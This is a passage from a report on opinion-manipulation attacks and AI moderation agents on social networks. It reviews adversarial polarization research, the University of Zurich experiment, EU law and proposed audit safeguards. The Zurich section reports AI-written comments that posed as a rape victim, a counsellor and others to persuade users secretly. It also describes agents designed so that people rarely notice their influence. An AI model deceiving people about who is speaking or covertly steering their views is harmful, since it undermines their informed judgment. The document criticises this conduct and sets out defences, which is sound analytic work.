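In *Network disruption*, Chen and Rácz (2020) prove that an attacker who takes over *k* accounts and can give them any internal opinions raises polarization by at most 3*k*, where polarization is the sum of squared distances from the average opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with 1% of the accounts could add no more than 12% of the largest possible value. This limit is reassuring for a small attack, but it exceeds the largest possible value once the attacker controls more than about 8% of accounts. Their limit on disagreement between neighbours is weaker because it also grows with the number of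 links of the best-connected user. In tests on artificial networks and on Reddit and Twitter data, the damage generally rose in proportion to the number of accounts, and crude methods often did nearly as well as a greedy one.

The shape of the network also limits an attack. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, start with a population that agrees and give the attacker a budget $R^2$, the sum of the squared changes to internal opinions. They prove that the highest possible total of polarization and disagreement is

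$$\frac{R^2}{1+\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, is the spectral gap described earlier, which is small when the camps are weakly linked. For the twelve-user network it is 0.26, so an attacker can turn up to 79% of the budget into discord. If the same total link weight were spread evenly over every pair of users, the figure would be 33%. Networks that are already split into weakly connected camps are thus the easiest to inflame. Gaitonde and colleagues also find that an attacker usually gains power when people form opinions in one network, such as a social media platform, and disagree in another, such as a workplace.

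Keeping users' opinions secret offers little protection against attackers who want to increase disagreement. Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, compared attackers who know everyone's opinion with attackers who know only the links between users. The better-informed attackers increased disagreement by at most about 1.4 times as much as the others did, and their advantage tended to be larger where opinions already varied widely. With 1% of users radicalized, disagreement rose by 7% on one Twitter network and by 334% on another that had started with much more agreement. These figures assume that an attacker can make the chosen users as extreme as the attacker likes, which Tu and colleagues caution may be too strong an assumption.

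An operator could also add links to change which side has a majority. *Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) studies how new links shift the median opinion. It proves that finding the best links is NP-hard, but that doesn't protect a network, because an attacker needs only a good enough choice. In the paper's tests, adding about 5% more links reversed the majority on a Reddit network, 11% did so on a network of political blogs and 27% on a Twitter network. That is 1.6 to 3.6 new links per user, and the results assume that users accept all of them. The attempts failed when supporters of the desired side were poorly placed to influence others. On the Twitter network, no method succeeded when the best-connected users were also the most easily influenced.

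A well-meant intervention could have the same effect. Suppose two people hold opinions of −0.2, a third holds +1, and none of them are linked. If a platform links the third person to the other two, the three express +0.1, +0.1 and +0.4. The polarization index falls from 0.36 to 0.06 and the average stays at +0.2, but the majority has switched from negative to positive. An operator who watched only the index and the average would miss this.

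Gaitonde and colleagues show that a defender can efficiently calculate how to divide limited protection among users. This protection could be training that makes people harder to fool with bots and fake news. Secure accounts make takeovers harder, and links between camps make the network more resistant to attack. Tu and colleagues suggest that their findings could inform rules on what data platforms share. A public map of who follows whom is useful to an attacker, but outside auditors need it too, so controlled access is better than publishing the map or keeping it secret.

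### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 accounts took part and that the released archive contains 1,532 comments. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and told users in April 2025.

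The researchers also used AI to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions, which falsely told the AI that these users had given informed consent.

In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers called the forum an ethical setting because its users ask for arguments against their own views. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They also said they had personalized comments using only broad traits, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate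 Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* points out that this doesn't fully match their registered plan, which included instructing the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more convincing.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected they were debating bots. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first, but could not accept anyone manipulating members.

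The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow it. The university gave the project's leader a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

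The forum's members had asked for counterarguments, which is the best part of the defence, but they had asked other people, under rules that excluded AI. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, and an AI has neither. The researchers' manual checks therefore let through more than 600 false claims about who was speaking. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that labelling AI accounts isn't enough, and that auditors should also examine how an AI makes itself seem credible.

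Later experiments weaken the claim that the study required secrecy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, participants agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive information but did not know when, so the chatbot could still argue covertly. A monitoring system alerted the researchers to unsafe conversations. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, told them they were talking to an AI, and corrected the false claims before they left.

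Consent is harder to obtain for a moderation agent because the agent is meant to influence the neighbours of the users it selects, and permission from those users doesn't cover their neighbours. Some designers consider it an advantage that people rarely notice the change, as with the agent that hides contacts.

### European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as an operator estimates people's opinions. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Inferred opinions can count too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection extends to data from which someone could deduce sensitive information. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public, which might include a public retweet. The Court interpreted that exception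 narrowly in a 2023 case about Meta, so it is a weak basis for scoring people by whom they follow. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of such data.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, governs what platforms do with feeds and accounts. All but the smallest companies must explain the main factors behind their platforms' recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, assess and act to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and undergo an independent audit every year. They must assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, which probably includes an agent that reshapes political exposure. A platform could argue that the agent itself reduces risk, since the Act lists changes to recommender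 systems among the possible measures for doing so.

Under the same Act, users can demand reasons and appeal when a platform suspends them or demotes their posts for illegal content or for breaking its terms. But a moderation agent may select users who have neither posted illegal content nor broken the terms. The platform would then have no obvious ground for suspending them, and if an ordinary ranking change made their posts less visible, they might have nothing to appeal against. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025, so they may be able to detect such effects even if the affected users can't.

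The AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. As Jaidka and Ahmed note, the ban covers purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. It applies only where the technique causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a slight, undisclosed change to a feed may well be legal, while a bot that invents a life story to change votes is much more likely to be banned. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk to people have had to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also classes systems intended to influence voting as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, so deployers need to check which date now applies.

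### The case for acting

A platform that rejects a moderation agent still has to decide what to show people. Wang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a recommender uses past clicks to choose posts, and those posts then shape the next clicks. They cite web-tracking research in which reaching news through social media and search increased the ideological distance between the news that different people read. The evidence is mixed, and some recommenders preserve variety. But the experiment in which X's algorithm moved users towards conservative positions shows that an existing feed can influence politics without anyone intending it.

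If unnoticed influence on political opinions needs justification and safeguards, that applies to feeds built to maximize engagement as well as to interventions meant to reduce polarization. But this doesn't entitle an operator to replace one hidden influence with another. The argument is most convincing for small, reversible changes that users can see and switch off, and it does little to justify suspending people who have broken no rules. Wang and colleagues report that controls over the feed can make people more aware of filter bubbles and reduce extremity, although their effect on political variety is mixed.

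### What an assessor should require

An assessor should begin by asking for a written goal and the name of whoever set it. The goal should be one that the people affected can discuss and the operator can measure, such as "reduce hostility between supporters of the main parties". "Lower the polarization index" is inadequate because few of those people could tell whether they agree with it. If the goal involves moving people towards a midpoint, the operator should also explain why that midpoint is acceptable on the particular issue.

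The operator should test the agent by deliberately adding errors to the opinion data. In one test, the operator reverses 10% or 20% of the opinion labels, lets the agent choose users from the altered data, and scores those choices with the original data. In a second test, all the errors go in one camp, since real mistakes are rarely spread evenly. The operator should then test the same chosen users under a different opinion model. If the plan helps under Friedkin-Johnsen but makes people more extreme under biased assimilation, the operator should not deploy it without evidence about which model fits that community.

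A small trial with informed volunteers comes after that, with surveys of opinions and hostility. It should include some of the volunteers' contacts, who also need to consent, because the predicted benefit depends on them. The trial is useful for finding serious harm and for learning how many of the selected users refuse, complain or leave, but it is too small to establish that the agent works. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a trial with 200 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, while the live feed experiments found shifts of around 2. Detecting 2 points would take roughly 2,450 people per group, and more if the operator assigns whole communities.

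The operator should also list every action the agent may take. The list should not include removing users, and suspensions should be left to ordinary rule enforcement. The operator should cap how much of any user's feed the agent can change and how heavily it can draw on one group. Any AI that talks to users should identify itself as an AI and never invent a biography.

People can appeal only if they know that an agent has selected them. They should be able to see the opinion it has assigned to them, correct or delete it, and opt out without losing their accounts. A person with the authority to reverse the decision should handle each appeal.

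Outside auditors should have access to the code, the reward, the complete list of selected users and the survey data, including results from failed trials. They should check the average and median opinion as well as the index, and compare selection and error rates between groups. They can also use the adversarial models to estimate how much damage someone could do by taking over the agent.

Before the trial starts, the operator should write down what would end it, such as a rise in hostility, a shift in the median beyond a fixed limit, or one camp leaving the platform faster than the other. Someone who doesn't benefit from the project should have the power to stop it. Links that people form under the agent can outlast it, as they did in the X experiment, so the operator should also record every link the agent prompts and offer users an easy way to remove them.
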